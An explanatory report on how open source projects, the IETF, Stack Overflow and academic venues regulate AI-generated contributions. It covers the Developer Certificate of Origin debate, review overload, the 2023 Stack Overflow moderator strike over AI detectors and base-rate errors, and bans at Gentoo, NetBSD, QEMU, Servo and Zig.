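# Rules on AI-generated contributions in open source projects, standards bodies, Stack Overflow and academic venues

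## What a contribution is and who checks it

Open source software projects, technical standards bodies, question-and-answer sites and academic venues all publish work by people they do not employ and depend on other people, mostly unpaid, to check it. Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes text and code, has made such work much quicker to produce. Since December 2022, when the programming site Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT, many of these communities have adopted rules on what people may submit with AI help. Some ban AI help entirely, but more allow it on conditions. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 open source policies and found that about five in six permitted or encouraged AI in code.

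Here, a contribution is anything a member or outsider submits for others to check, such as code, a bug report, an answer, a draft standard, an email to a working group, a paper or a review of a paper. Each community checks contributions in its own way, which limits the rules on AI it can enforce.

### How four communities check work

Anyone may read and copy the source code of an open source program, but only its maintainers decide what goes into the official version. On GitHub, the largest host of such projects, an outsider copies the project, edits the copy and opens a pull request. GitHub's *Creating a pull request from a fork* describes a pull request as a proposal to merge one branch of the code into another. Reviewers read the change, comment on particular lines and suggest corrections. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three possible verdicts: comment, approve or request changes.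 Administrators can require approvals before anyone merges the code. Most large projects also run automated tests, which catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. Once the code is merged, the maintainers have to keep it working, often long after the contributor has left.

At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols the internet runs on, a proposal begins as an Internet-Draft. Anyone can write one, and the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page warns that drafts have no formal status. The author takes the draft to a working group, whose chairs ask whether the group wants to adopt it. If it does, the group revises the text until the chairs issue a last call for objections and send the draft to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, the directors who oversee the standards process. One director evaluates the draft, the whole IETF gets a last call, and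 the steering group ballots on it. A director who enters a "DISCUSS" blocks the draft until the authors have dealt with the objection. Approved drafts are published in the RFC series, but only some RFCs are standards.

IETF working group chairs look for rough consensus instead of holding votes. According to IETF training slides for newcomers, a group reaches rough consensus when it has addressed every issue, even if it has not accommodated every objector. Five people with a good technical objection can therefore hold up a proposal that a hundred others support. The slides also note that everyone is a volunteer and that "nobody is obliged to read or listen".

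On Stack Overflow, an answer appears when its author posts it, and other users check it afterwards. Readers vote it up or down, and the votes earn the author reputation, which unlocks powers over other people's posts. Under the scheme in Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009), a user needed 15 points to flag a post, 2,000 to edit any post and 20,000 to vote to delete a badly rated answer (the figures may have changed since). The designers wanted to spread moderation over thousands of small efforts by ordinary users. Elected volunteer moderators handle the flags and anything else that users cannot settle themselves. A single moderator's vote is binding, and moderators can suspend or delete accounts, according to *Who are the site moderators, and what is their role here?*, a help page for Stack Exchange, the network to which Stack Overflow belongs.

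Academic peer review is slower and more private. Authors send a paper to a journal or conference, where an editor or programme chair may immediately reject it for breaking the venue's rules, which is called a desk rejection. Papers that pass go to a few specialists, usually unpaid and anonymous, who write reports. The authors can often reply before an editor or senior reviewer decides. Reviewers judge whether the methods could support the conclusions, but they seldom rerun an experiment. They trust that the authors did what the paper describes and read the works it cites.

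### The Developer Certificate of Origin

A reviewer can judge whether code works, but cannot tell from reading it whether the contributor had the right to submit it. Many open source projects address this with a short statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). It grew out of a lawsuit in the early 2000s, in which the company SCO Group alleged that the Linux kernel contained its code without permission. The kernel's maintainers responded by recording who submitted each change and having that person vouch for it.

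The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* guide, from the non-profit that hosts Linux and many other projects, reproduces the text. A contributor certifies one of three things:

- The contribution "was created in whole or in part by me", and the contributor has the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- The contribution builds on earlier work that, to the best of the contributor's knowledge, carries a suitable open source licence allowing its submission.
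- The contribution came, unmodified, from some other person who had certified it.

In a further clause, the contributor agrees that the record is public and permanent. The contributor signs by adding a "Signed-off-by" line, with a name and an email address, to the message that accompanies the change, and does not have to say which of the three statements applies. A bot can hold up any pull request that lacks the line, but it cannot check whether the certification is true.

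All three statements presuppose a person, and AI output fits none of them well. It is unclear whether someone who typed a prompt created the resulting code "in part". Nobody can readily tell which earlier works a model drew on for a given function, so a statement made to the best of the contributor's knowledge may rest on very little. A model is not "some other person" who can certify anything. Some developers conclude that no one can legitimately sign for AI-assisted code, and some projects that use the DCO have banned such code for that reason.

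Red Hat, which sells Linux software and acknowledges a commercial interest in AI's success, disagrees. Its *AI-assisted development and open source* argues that the DCO never required every line to be the signer's own creative expression. Developers have always signed off on routine code that copyright does not protect, it says, and the signature means that a person has taken some care and accepts responsibility. Red Hat also says it has seen no credible evidence that widely used tools systematically copy substantial portions of their training data. It says any early reports of copying that held up typically involved users who were trying to make the tool copy.

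The argument about responsibility is a fair reading of a text that says "in whole or in part". The argument about copying is weaker than it looks, because a low average rate of copying does not help a contributor who has to vouch for a particular passage and cannot trace its source. Both camps agree that a human has to sign. The Linux kernel's rules, as FossID's *Linux kernel AI coding policy* summarises them, forbid AI agents from adding the sign-off line. OpenInfra's *AI policy*, which covers the OpenStack cloud software among other projects, asks for a label on AI-assisted work in addition to the human signature.

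### The starting position: treat it like any other code

The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* allows contributors to submit content that AI wrote in whole or in part. It says that open source has always judged contributions on technical merit through peer review, and that AI-generated code "should be treated no differently". Contributors should check that the AI tool's terms of use place no restrictions on its output that conflict with the project's licence. If the output includes other people's copyrighted material, they should also confirm that they have permission to use it, and pass on the attribution and licence terms. The guidance points to tools that suppress or flag output resembling existing code.

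Both checks concern intellectual property. The guidance does not require contributors to disclose AI use or show that they understand the result, and it relies on ordinary review to handle whatever they submit.

The Linux Foundation did not date the guidance, which makes its standing harder to establish. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which is part of the Linux Foundation, still cited it as current in March 2026, and there is no sign of a replacement since. The guidance has always let individual projects add their own rules, and many have. The Academy Software Foundation (ASWF), which looks after open source software for film production, asks contributors to state whether they used AI and for what purpose, and to be able to explain the work. The permission appears to stand, but "no differently" no longer accurately describes practice in parts of the Linux Foundation.

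### Cheap to write, expensive to check

The main change was in the number of submissions a stranger could produce in an afternoon. In GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026), Ashley Wolf, the company's director of open source programmes, recalls that when projects ran on mailing lists, a newcomer had to subscribe, watch how the community behaved, format a patch correctly and explain why it mattered. The effort did not guarantee good code, but most people who made it had engaged with the project. It also kept out people who might have had something to offer, and projects made contributing easier through pull requests and labels marking tasks suitable for beginners. Generative AI then removed most of the remaining effort. A pull request now takes seconds to generate, and in Wolf's words the "cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not."

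A maintainer of Kyverno, a CNCF project that enforces rules on how organisations configure their computing clusters, wrote in a chat message, "20 PRs opened in 15 minutes". Colleagues asked whether the pull requests were any good and whether bots had made them. One said the number alone was discouraging. According to CNCF's account, each pull request, whether written by a person or a bot, still needed someone to read and understand it, judge whether it was correct and secure, consider whether the project could maintain it for years, and usually write back with questions. More than one person had to review each one. Even at ten minutes each, the twenty would take one reviewer more than three hours, while other contributors' work waited.

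The account never establishes that AI wrote the twenty submissions, so it is only suggestive evidence about AI. It still illustrates how review work adds up, because the reviewers had to do the same work either way and could not know in advance which submissions deserved it. Kyverno later adopted an AI usage policy, which CNCF attributes to the limits of human attention, not to resistance to AI.

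Unwanted submissions are older than generative AI. Wolf notes that maintainers had long received waves of reports from automated scanning tools, and that the incentives were already lopsided because a contributor may get credit for work the maintainer then has to maintain. But clumsy work used to be easier to spot. Autoware's *AI contribution policy*, from a project that makes self-driving software, warns that generated code "looks plausible even when it is wrong". If so, careless contributions may now take longer to reject.

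AI can also help with the checking, which complicates the claim that reviewing takes as much work as it always did. Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026) reports that several teams within Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, have been trying out AI review tools. One early obstacle was that only maintainers could request reviews from GitHub's Copilot assistant, so ordinary contributors could not have their work screened before a human saw it. GitHub is considering automated triage that would compare submissions with a project's guidelines and show maintainers where to look first. Tools like these could considerably reduce how much maintainers have to read. Under the arrangements described here, though, a person still decides what to merge, and the project still has to deal with the consequences.

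### The rules and the reasons for them

Communities have responded with a few rules, which they often combine. The strictest is a ban, such as the one at NLnet Labs, which makes software for the internet's naming and routing systems and accepts no language-model output in code or documentation. A ban is simple to state, but enforcing it depends on contributors' honesty or on somebody noticing violations.

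A disclosure rule has the same weakness and requires less. Contributors must say that they used AI, and sometimes which tool and how much. Projects disagree even about where to put the statement. OpenInfra recommends an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message, whereas Autoware forbids such lines and asks contributors to disclose AI use in the pull request description, in their own words.

Human-in-the-loop rules require contributors to review and understand the AI's output before submitting it, and to be able to explain it. PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use products, tells contributors to understand their code, test it and "be ready to explain". Autoware also asks for a written statement of how the contributor verified the change, as evidence that they did the checking. Of all the rules, this kind most directly addresses the imbalance in effort between writing and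 reviewing, because it gives submitters back some of the work that AI removed.

An accountability rule determines who is responsible for a contribution after it is made. The social network software Mastodon holds the human contributor solely responsible, whatever tools they used. Such a rule can seem like a formality to people who use AI agents every day. After *Updates to the AI usage policy* (Cosgrove, 2026) announced changes to the Kubernetes rules, one developer objected that re-creating a pull request made by Copilot, only so that the changes came from a human's account, was "just busy work". The complaint is reasonable if the developer has already read the code closely, but a pull request from a developer who has not read it looks the same to a reviewer.

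Other projects limit how much people may submit, or who may submit. Hora and colleagues give several examples. Kilo Code, an AI coding tool, asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at a time. Mypy, which checks Python programs for errors, closes pull requests from new contributors if a language model did most of the work. PocketBase, a small database package, stopped taking pull requests from anyone except existing collaborators and blamed "LLM spam". A project can enforce a cap on pull requests or a ban on outsiders without knowing how a contribution was written. But these limits burden newcomers acting in good faith, and GitHub concedes that the controls it has built for this purpose do too.

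Communities usually justify these rules on grounds of quality, reviewers' time, copyright or ethics. RedMonk's *Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), a survey by a technology analyst firm, tracks quality, copyright and ethics as projects' main concerns. Time is a separate concern because even correct code takes time to review. The maintainers of Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, complain of obviously AI-generated pull requests that run to thousands of lines and add features nobody asked for. More careful testing would not make these pull requests more welcome.

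Copyright worries include the DCO problem and the risk that a model may reproduce somebody's protected code. A related ethical charge is that AI companies trained their models on open source work and now produce output without the obligations its licences impose. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects, reports in *LLM-backed generative AI recommendations* that its member projects began regularly asking it for moral guidance on AI. The Conservancy supports project leaders who refuse all AI contributions.

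The reason a community gives for restricting AI-generated contributions partly determines which rule will satisfy it. If the concern is poor quality, a human-in-the-loop rule may be enough, because a contributor who understands and tests the code can fix it. Review can't resolve an objection to how a company trained its model, so a project with that objection has little use for anything short of a ban. A shortage of reviewers' time can lead to either rule. RedMonk finds that complete bans tend to cluster among lower-level system projects, where reviewers' time is scarcest, and a ban at least spares maintainers from working out whether the contributor understood each pull request.

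## Stack Overflow: the 2022 ban and the dispute over detectors

OpenAI released ChatGPT on Wednesday 30 November 2022, and by the following Monday Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators had banned it. The moderators who were on the site that weekend wrote the rule after consulting the company that runs the network. They called it temporary because they did not think so few moderators had the right to impose a permanent one.

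Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), the current text of the ban, keeps the original explanation for it. ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but usually looked plausible, and anyone could produce them in seconds. The site received thousands, many from people who lacked the knowledge or patience to check them. Someone with expertise often had to read an answer closely to establish that it was bad, and readers could see the wrong answers until volunteers got to them.

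The moderators decided to deal with the people posting these answers instead of judging each post. They banned using AI even to reword an answer, and said they would sanction users even if their posts "would otherwise be acceptable". That saved them from having to refute every answer, but moderators who had mostly needed to know whether a post was any good now also had to work out who or what had written it.

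At first the company helped by putting up a banner about the ban and giving moderators more freedom to suspend people. Jon Ericson's *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* (2023) quotes the rule then in force, which let moderators impose suspensions of up to 30 days, with or without a warning, on anyone who pasted in ChatGPT's output. The company also made new users wait 30 minutes between their first posts, up from three. It let each of the other sites in its network choose its own policy on AI-generated text. Sites that allow it must still treat it as somebody else's work and require users to credit the source.

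### The instruction of May 2023

On 29 May 2023 the company sent moderators across the network a private instruction that undid most of this. Stack Exchange (2023) published the full text two months later. Moderators were to stop relying on detectors, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and to stop suspending people for AI-generated content in general. The only evidence they could accept was an unsolicited admission by the author about that particular post. Obvious leftovers from a paste, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff date, counted as an admission. Moderators could still suspend someone for repeatedly posting poor answers, as long as they based the case on quality and not on AI use.

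A shorter public version followed the next day. It referred to "a very strict standard of evidence" but did not state that only an admission would meet it. Moderators could not publish the private text, so to ordinary users they seemed to be objecting to a fairly mild request.

The company's main evidence concerned false positives, meaning human-written posts that a detector wrongly attributes to AI. Its staff had run detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, and the detectors misclassified 32% of the posts, give or take six percentage points. Requiring two detectors to agree reduced this to about 12%. The company also cited outside research in which detectors misjudged between 45% and 80% of texts by non-native English speakers.

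The company then looked for signs of the same bias in moderators' decisions. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of activity would predict, users in Bangladesh 2.7 times as many, and users in the United States 0.6 times as many. The company blamed the detection tools and said it did not think moderators were consciously biased. But it had no data on how much people in each country used ChatGPT, and several moderators pointed out that heavier use would produce the same pattern.

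### Why detectors fail at scale

The company's survey measured how often detectors flag human writing. A moderator looking at a flagged post needs to know something else, namely how likely it is that AI really wrote it, and that depends on how common AI posts are. Let *p* be the share of posts that AI wrote, *s* the share of those posts that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human-written posts that it wrongly flags. Correct flags then amount to *sp* of all posts and wrong flags to *f*(1 − *p*), so the share of flags that are right is

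*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

On a hypothetical site with 10,000 posts, 5% of them AI-written, a detector that catches 90% of AI posts and has a 5% false positive rate would flag 450 of the 500 AI posts and 475 of the 9,500 human ones. A moderator who acted on every flag would punish innocent people slightly more often than guilty ones, even though this detector is much better than the ones the company tested. If AI posts fell to 1% of the total, the detector would produce 90 correct flags and 495 wrong ones.

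The company confused these two quantities in its instruction. It estimated that trusting either of two detectors would give an error rate of around 50%, then restated this as half of all flagged posts being wrong. The survey could not show that because it used only posts written before ChatGPT existed, so every flag in it was necessarily wrong.

The company was still right to distrust the tools. It later estimated that AI had written about 2.5% of Stack Overflow's answers in early 2023, and it said the highest false positive rate it could consider accepting was one in 50. At those rates, people would have written more than four in ten of the flagged answers, even if the detector caught every AI answer.

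This assumes that someone runs the detector on every post. If the invented detector checked only posts that users had reported as suspicious, and AI had written half of those, then every 10,000 checks would produce 4,500 correct flags and 250 wrong ones, so about 95% of the flags would be correct. This improvement depends on the detector and the users making mistakes for different reasons. If a stiff, formal style both makes readers suspicious and triggers the detector, checking the reported posts with it adds little.

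One commenter suggested checking several posts by the same person to reduce errors, but this has a similar weakness. The company had warned that a detector that misjudges one answer may well misjudge others by the same author. Conference organisers looking for AI-written peer reviews also have to account for detector errors.

### The strike

Moderators began organising on 1 June and announced a strike on 5 June. They stopped handling flags, and volunteers switched off SmokeDetector, their spam-detection tool. Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow moderators strike over limited authority to remove AI-generated content* (2023) reported that 15 of Stack Overflow's 24 moderators had joined. Spam and unhandled flags soon piled up, especially on the larger sites.

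By 9 June more than 1,100 people had signed the strikers' open letter, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). The network had 538 moderators. Mithical, a moderator who later negotiated for the strikers, said 127 took part, including most of the network's most active teams. Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice president of community, called them a "small number of moderators (22%)". Mithical's count is close to that, at about 24% of the total. But both percentages count a moderator who rarely logs in the same as one who clears flags every day, so they probably understate the share of the work that stopped.

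The strikers complained that the new policy prevented them from checking quality properly and that the company had imposed it without consulting them, DevClass reported at the time. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025), in *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, give most weight to the lack of consultation. They analysed 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Many traced the breakdown to 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator without warning and others resigned in protest. A former moderator told them that the same AI problem in 2015 would probably not have led to a strike.

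The interviewees agreed to talk about the dispute a year or more later, so they may have been unusually attached to the community or unusually angry with the company. Still, moderators' posts from the strike support the interviewees' account. Many were about the secrecy of the instruction and the lack of consultation, and some users who disliked detectors were just as angry as those who trusted them. Mistrust grew that June, when it emerged that the company had stopped publishing the free archive of the network's content, which volunteers regarded as a guarantee that their work would remain public.

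### The company's figures and the moderators' reply

On 7 June the company released more of its evidence. It had tested a detector hosted by Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, on 500 answers written before ChatGPT. The detector scores each text from 0 to 1, and the user chooses the threshold at which a text counts as AI-generated. At a threshold of 0.5 it flagged about 18% of the human answers, and at 0.9 about 8%. Meeting the company's limit of 2% required a threshold of 0.9975, but too few answers scored near that level for the estimate to be reliable. A threshold that high might also miss most AI text.

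Stack Exchange then compared suspension rates before and after the ban. Before it, about 0.4% of people who posted three or more answers in a week were suspended within three weeks. Afterwards, 6.6% were. The company reasoned that if all the suspended users were using ChatGPT, Stack Overflow should have been getting at least 330 AI answers a week, but it estimated that there were only 70 to 100. It concluded that moderators were probably suspending many people who had done nothing wrong.

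The company based the lower estimate on the number of drafts saved for each answer, which is a fragile measure. The site automatically saves a draft a few seconds after a user stops typing, so someone who pastes in a finished answer leaves fewer drafts than someone who writes it on the page. The method cannot identify individual AI answers, because many people write their own answers elsewhere and paste them in. The company instead tracked the ratio of answers with few drafts to answers with many, and took changes since ChatGPT's release as a sign of how much AI text was being posted. By this measure, AI answers had levelled off at about 700 a week in early 2023 and had since fallen steeply.

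A user named Gilles replied that the company's measure worked only if people who used ChatGPT kept behaving in the same way. Pasting an answer too quickly could trigger a test meant to block bots, which gave them a reason to slow down. Others thought people were changing a few words to disguise the text and saving drafts along the way. Either habit would remove AI answers from the company's chart while people were still posting them. One commenter had just found a user who had posted 14 apparent ChatGPT answers in an hour, roughly the number the company expected from the whole site in a day. That is only an anecdote, and it relies on the kind of judgement the company was questioning, but the company had not shown that its measure still worked.

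Moderators also said the company had misunderstood how they made decisions. They knew detectors were unreliable, and most said they used them little or not at all. They looked for people who suddenly posted long answers in quick succession, for a style unlike the person's earlier writing, and for confident references to functions that did not exist. They had offered to take a blind test, but the company had not yet accepted.

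The company and the moderators also disagreed about appeals. The company said staff could normally verify a moderator's decision when a suspended user complained, but could not in many of the AI cases. A Stack Overflow moderator replied that staff had contacted the team about only three such appeals. In one, the user had admitted using ChatGPT, and in another the moderators had satisfied staff that the posts came from it. In the third, staff agreed that the user was probably not writing a fresh answer to each question. During the later negotiations, it emerged that the company had instructed staff in internal guidance almost never to ask moderators to explain a decision. Some of the decisions that staff could not verify may therefore have been ones they never asked moderators about.

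Neither side could say how many suspensions were wrong. The company acknowledged that it could not list the mistakes, because it would need a reliable way to tell who had written what. The moderators had no such method either, though one later searched users' replies to warnings and found about a hundred posts for which users confirmed they had used AI. Those cases show that some decisions were right, but not whether users who protested their innocence or left without replying had used AI. The company had a fair point that nobody should lose an account on evidence that a second person cannot check. Its remedy went much further, since hardly anyone who breaks a rule admits it.

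### The settlement

Three representatives of the strikers and three of the company negotiated for several weeks on a private chat server run by two people outside the talks. They announced an agreement on 2 August 2023, and moderators then voted 50 to 0 in favour of ending the strike.

Moderators regained the power to remove posts for being AI-generated. They could act on one strong sign, one that almost never occurs in human writing, or on several weaker ones. They would first warn users, then impose longer suspensions on those who continued, instead of starting with a 30-day suspension. Moderators and experienced users would propose further signs, the company's researchers would help test them, and staff had to approve each one. The list stayed private so that people could not use it to avoid detection.

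The company also accepted limits on its own conduct. It could no longer order moderators to take action against users without a public policy supporting it, and it had to give moderators at least seven business days to comment on any binding network-wide policy. It promised to keep publishing the archive and to have staff ask moderators about unclear appeals. Judging by moderators' records, many of the people they had warned or suspended had never heard of the ban, so the company agreed to show a notice to anyone who pasted text into the answer box.

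This settled who could decide and on what kind of evidence. Whether moderators were any good at spotting AI was left to an experiment.

### Later tests of people and software

The company ran its test in September 2023, showing moderators screenshots of programming answers, some written by people and some by GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Moderators complained that they could not see the question, the author or the author's other posts, and that most of the AI text they dealt with came from weaker, free models. The complaint about missing context was fair, but using GPT-4 looks more reasonable now because free chatbots have long since surpassed it.

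Two users, Mithical and wizzwizz4, ran a rival test that November and reported it in *Moderator-run AI detection accuracy experiment results* (2024). They built a mock question-and-answer site from old posts on Stack Exchange sites that had closed years before ChatGPT, and added answers from ChatGPT, Bing and Google's Bard. Participants could see the question, the timing and the author's history. Thirty-three people, 11 of them current moderators, made 1,310 judgements. They scored 92% on human posts and 74% on AI posts, with partial credit for judgements that were nearly right. Moderators did no better than ordinary users.

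Most mistakes were therefore failures to spot AI text, which is the safer error if the penalty is a suspension. People who were confident of their judgement did better still. They recognised AI in 256 of the 525 judgements on purely AI-written posts, and wrongly saw AI involvement in 17 of the 655 on purely human ones. About 94% of these confident accusations were correct within the experiment.

But AI had written nearly half the posts in the experiment. If the same people read all 10,000 posts on the invented site above, they would make about 244 correct accusations and 247 wrong ones. Human judgement, like software, is not reliable enough to justify a penalty unless there is already some reason to suspect the post. Moderators usually have a reason, because somebody has reported the post, and they can also ask a colleague. However, the participants were volunteers who all saw the posts in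 the same order, and the experiment's designers advised against drawing firm conclusions. They also warned that newer models might be harder to recognise.

Detection software has clearly improved. By 2025 the commercial detector Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on a large collection of texts of different types and lengths. It remained accurate on passages of about 50 words and on text that had been through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI output to escape detection. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, also outperformed the open-source detector RoBERTa.

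A lower false positive rate greatly reduces the base-rate problem. If the detector on the invented site wrongly flagged one human post in 1,000 instead of one in 20, it would produce about ten wrong flags alongside its 450 correct ones. The company's findings from 2023 are therefore poor evidence against the best detectors available now. A site would still have to measure the error rate on its own posts, since short technical answers full of code are not much like essays or news articles. It would also have to repeat the measurement as models change, and decide what to do about people who used AI to tidy up answers they had worked out themselves. Stack Overflow forbids that too, and it is harder to recognise. In the moderators' experiment, only 8 of the 32 people who judged the one post of this kind identified it correctly.

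### What the ban changed

The ban's effect on the site is difficult to isolate because it came five days after ChatGPT's release. *Unraveling the Impact*, a study by Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues in *Information Systems Research*, tries to isolate it by comparing Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a forum on Reddit. The study measures how posts changed on each site after the ban and attributes the difference between the two changes to the ban. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two sites would have changed in parallel without the ban.

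Answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive in tone relative to those on Reddit, and they received more upvotes. The researchers found no discernible change in the questions. But people posted fewer questions and answers, and the number of first-time contributors appeared to fall. In Borwankar and colleagues' supplementary results, weekly answers declined more steeply among users with higher reputations, on whom the site depends most.

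The researchers think contributors put more into their answers to show that they had knowledge of their own. But moderators were deleting large numbers of AI answers, which would raise the average quality of the rest even if nobody wrote differently. AI answers may also have been making Reddit worse, so that Stack Overflow improved only relative to Reddit.

To test their explanation, the researchers looked at Italy's temporary nationwide block on ChatGPT and found a similar pattern. They also recruited 440 people online and asked them to imagine answering a question on a forum that had stopped allowing AI. Only half were told that AI remained available on other platforms, as it did when Stack Overflow banned it. Participants rated how their answer would change on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they expected to put in more effort (0.62), be friendlier (0.38) and show slightly more depth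 of knowledge (0.11).

The result for effort is plausible but unsurprising, since writing an answer takes more work than asking an AI for one. The result for depth is very small. Both results are also predictions by people who knew they were comparing two policies and could probably guess what the researchers expected. The experiment makes it more likely that some contributors changed how they wrote, but it can't show how much of the improvement on Stack Overflow came from those changes rather than from deletions.

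The fall in posting is even harder to attribute to the ban. INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* describes research that found a 25% drop in activity on Stack Overflow within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where access to ChatGPT was restricted. People who could ask a chatbot had less need to post questions there. The company had argued in 2023 that this could not explain the loss of people who answered questions, because the number posting three or more answers a week had fallen by 42% while the number of questions for each of them had risen. But the remaining questions may have been harder or less interesting, and people may lose the habit of answering on a site that others are visibly leaving. Wrongful suspensions probably drove some contributors away, though nobody has shown that they account for much of the decline.

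### The ban in 2026

The "temporary" ban has outlasted the dispute. As of 29 July 2026, Stack Overflow prohibited all use of generative AI in posts, with an exception for what users write about themselves in their profiles. Its moderators still justify the ban by the low rate of correct answers from ChatGPT and similar tools, a reason that dates from 2022 and has become much weaker as models have improved. According to Techzine's summary, the site also reasons that people come to Stack Overflow expecting answers from humans and that AI cannot reliably cite its sources. Another argument in that summary is that anyone who wants an AI answer can easily get one elsewhere, which becomes a stronger argument as models improve.

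The company has meanwhile looked for ways to use AI answers without simply letting people post them. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes an experiment called Answer Assistant, in which software drafts an answer that stays hidden until community members have verified and edited it. The company limited the trial to sites whose moderators agreed to take part, and left Stack Overflow's ban in place. The arrangement removes the need to guess where an answer came from and keeps unreviewed errors from readers, but it still needs volunteers who know enough to find the mistakes in each draft.

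## Projects that refuse AI-generated code

Some open source projects decline everything they believe AI has written. Open source maintainers can decline a change for almost any reason, whereas Stack Overflow's moderators had to justify deleting posts and suspending people. Projects with such bans are a small minority of those with AI policies. Open Source Says No, a catalogue of these bans, listed 22 projects in November 2026.

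Five of the best-known bans come from the Linux distribution Gentoo, the operating system NetBSD, the hardware emulator and virtual machine software QEMU, the browser engine Servo, and the programming language Zig.

| Project | In force | What the ban covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | April 2024 | Anything made with AI assistance | Software that Gentoo packages but does not write |
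| NetBSD | May 2024 | AI-generated code | Code that the core team has approved in writing |
| Servo | By April 2025 | AI-generated code, documentation, issues, comments and all other contributions | No exceptions, though developers have discussed some |
| QEMU | June 2025 | Patches that include or derive from AI output | AI for research, analysis and debugging; AI-assisted bug reports |
| Zig | By late 2025 | AI-generated code and text, and AI help with editing, translation, ideas or finding bugs | Nothing |

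### What counts as using AI

Gentoo's council unanimously approved its ban on 14 April 2024, as Górny (2024) announced. The ban covers content created "with the assistance of" AI language tools, not only code written entirely by a model. Górny's original proposal listed code, documentation, messages, bug reports and ebuilds, the scripts Gentoo uses to install software. It excluded upstream projects, the programs that Gentoo distributes but others write, because Gentoo has little say in how they are written. The council can revisit the ban if someone presents a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns.

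Hackaday (2024) reported in May that NetBSD had extended its existing rule on committing other people's code to cover AI-generated code. Developers who commit someone else's code must check its licence and ask the author whether any of it came from elsewhere. NetBSD presumes that AI-generated code is "tainted" because a model cannot reliably identify the sources of its output. The rule applies only to code.

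QEMU is more relaxed about private use of AI. Contributors may ask a chatbot to explain an algorithm or help find a bug, provided none of its output ends up in the patch. According to Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, the project also doesn't ban AI from its bug tracker, but it asks reporters to disclose its use.

Servo's ban, which Willison (2025) quotes, also covers "other probabilistic tools". Read strictly, that could include speech recognition and machine translation, which some contributors may need to take part at all. Azabani (2025), a Servo developer, suggested that the community consider exceptions for one tool and one purpose at a time, based on what problem the contributor faces, how well the tool deals with it and whether there is an alternative.

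Zig has the strictest rules of these projects. Its *Code of Conduct* forbids people from using a language model to correct their spelling, or from asking a chatbot for advice and then writing a comment in their own words. People who don't write English well may post in their own language and leave readers to translate it. Discussing chatbots is also forbidden. These rules apply only to the project's code repository and two chat services, and other Zig communities can set their own.

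### Can anyone certify what a model wrote?

QEMU bases its ban on the Developer Certificate of Origin, which every contributor must sign. QEMU's *Code provenance* argues that contributors must fully understand the copyright and licence status of their patches. Models are commonly trained on material with restrictive terms. Even training only on open source code would involve many licences, some of them incompatible with QEMU's. The project therefore does not see how someone submitting AI-generated code could make the certificate's statements about code that builds on earlier work or comes from someone else.

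The Linux kernel's maintainers interpret the Developer Certificate of Origin differently from QEMU's and let a person sign it for AI-assisted code. The clause on earlier work supports the kernel's reading, since it asks contributors to vouch for the code's license only to the best of their knowledge, while QEMU demands full understanding. But contributors who claim to have created the code must certify, without that qualification, that they have the right to submit it.

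Courts and copyright offices have said more about who owns AI output than about whether it copies other people's work. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not make someone the author of a model's output. Two months later, a US appeals court held that a copyrighted work needs a human author. Unowned code would be a fairly small problem for QEMU, because the project could not enforce its licence on those parts but would not infringe anyone's rights by including them.

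Copying is the more serious risk, and the law on it is less settled. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. The ruling shows that copying by a model can lead to liability, although the case involved lyrics rather than code and was against the company that made the model.

Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, proposed relaxing QEMU's ban, arguing that the balance of risk had changed. Projects that accept AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble, and Red Hat, where Bonzini works, had judged the risk acceptable. Bonzini conceded that a group of individual developers lacks a company's legal backing, and that even an unfounded dispute would distract them for a long time. The lack of lawsuits is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because somebody has to notice the copying first.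 By then, much other code may depend on it.

Bonzini proposed allowing AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, which the project could easily remove. AI would remain banned for core code unless a maintainer agreed beforehand. Contributors would add an "AI-used-for" line saying what AI had done, but would not have to name the model.

Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, supported most of this but objected to letting individual maintainers make exceptions. He said a maintainer can volunteer to do extra reviewing, but the whole project would have to deal with the consequences of copied code. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might be able to tell when code was so specific to QEMU that it was very unlikely to be a copy. Bonzini gave the example of adjusting QEMU's code to keep up with changes in the Linux kernel when a person had already settled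 the design of QEMU's code.

Maydell also disliked the exception for documentation. Code at least has to compile and pass tests, but only a human reader can catch a mistake in documentation. Documentation should also record what the developers intended, and a model that describes the existing code can't supply that. Tsirkin welcomed the help for non-native English speakers. RedMonk found that even projects with strict rules on code often make exceptions for documentation and translations.

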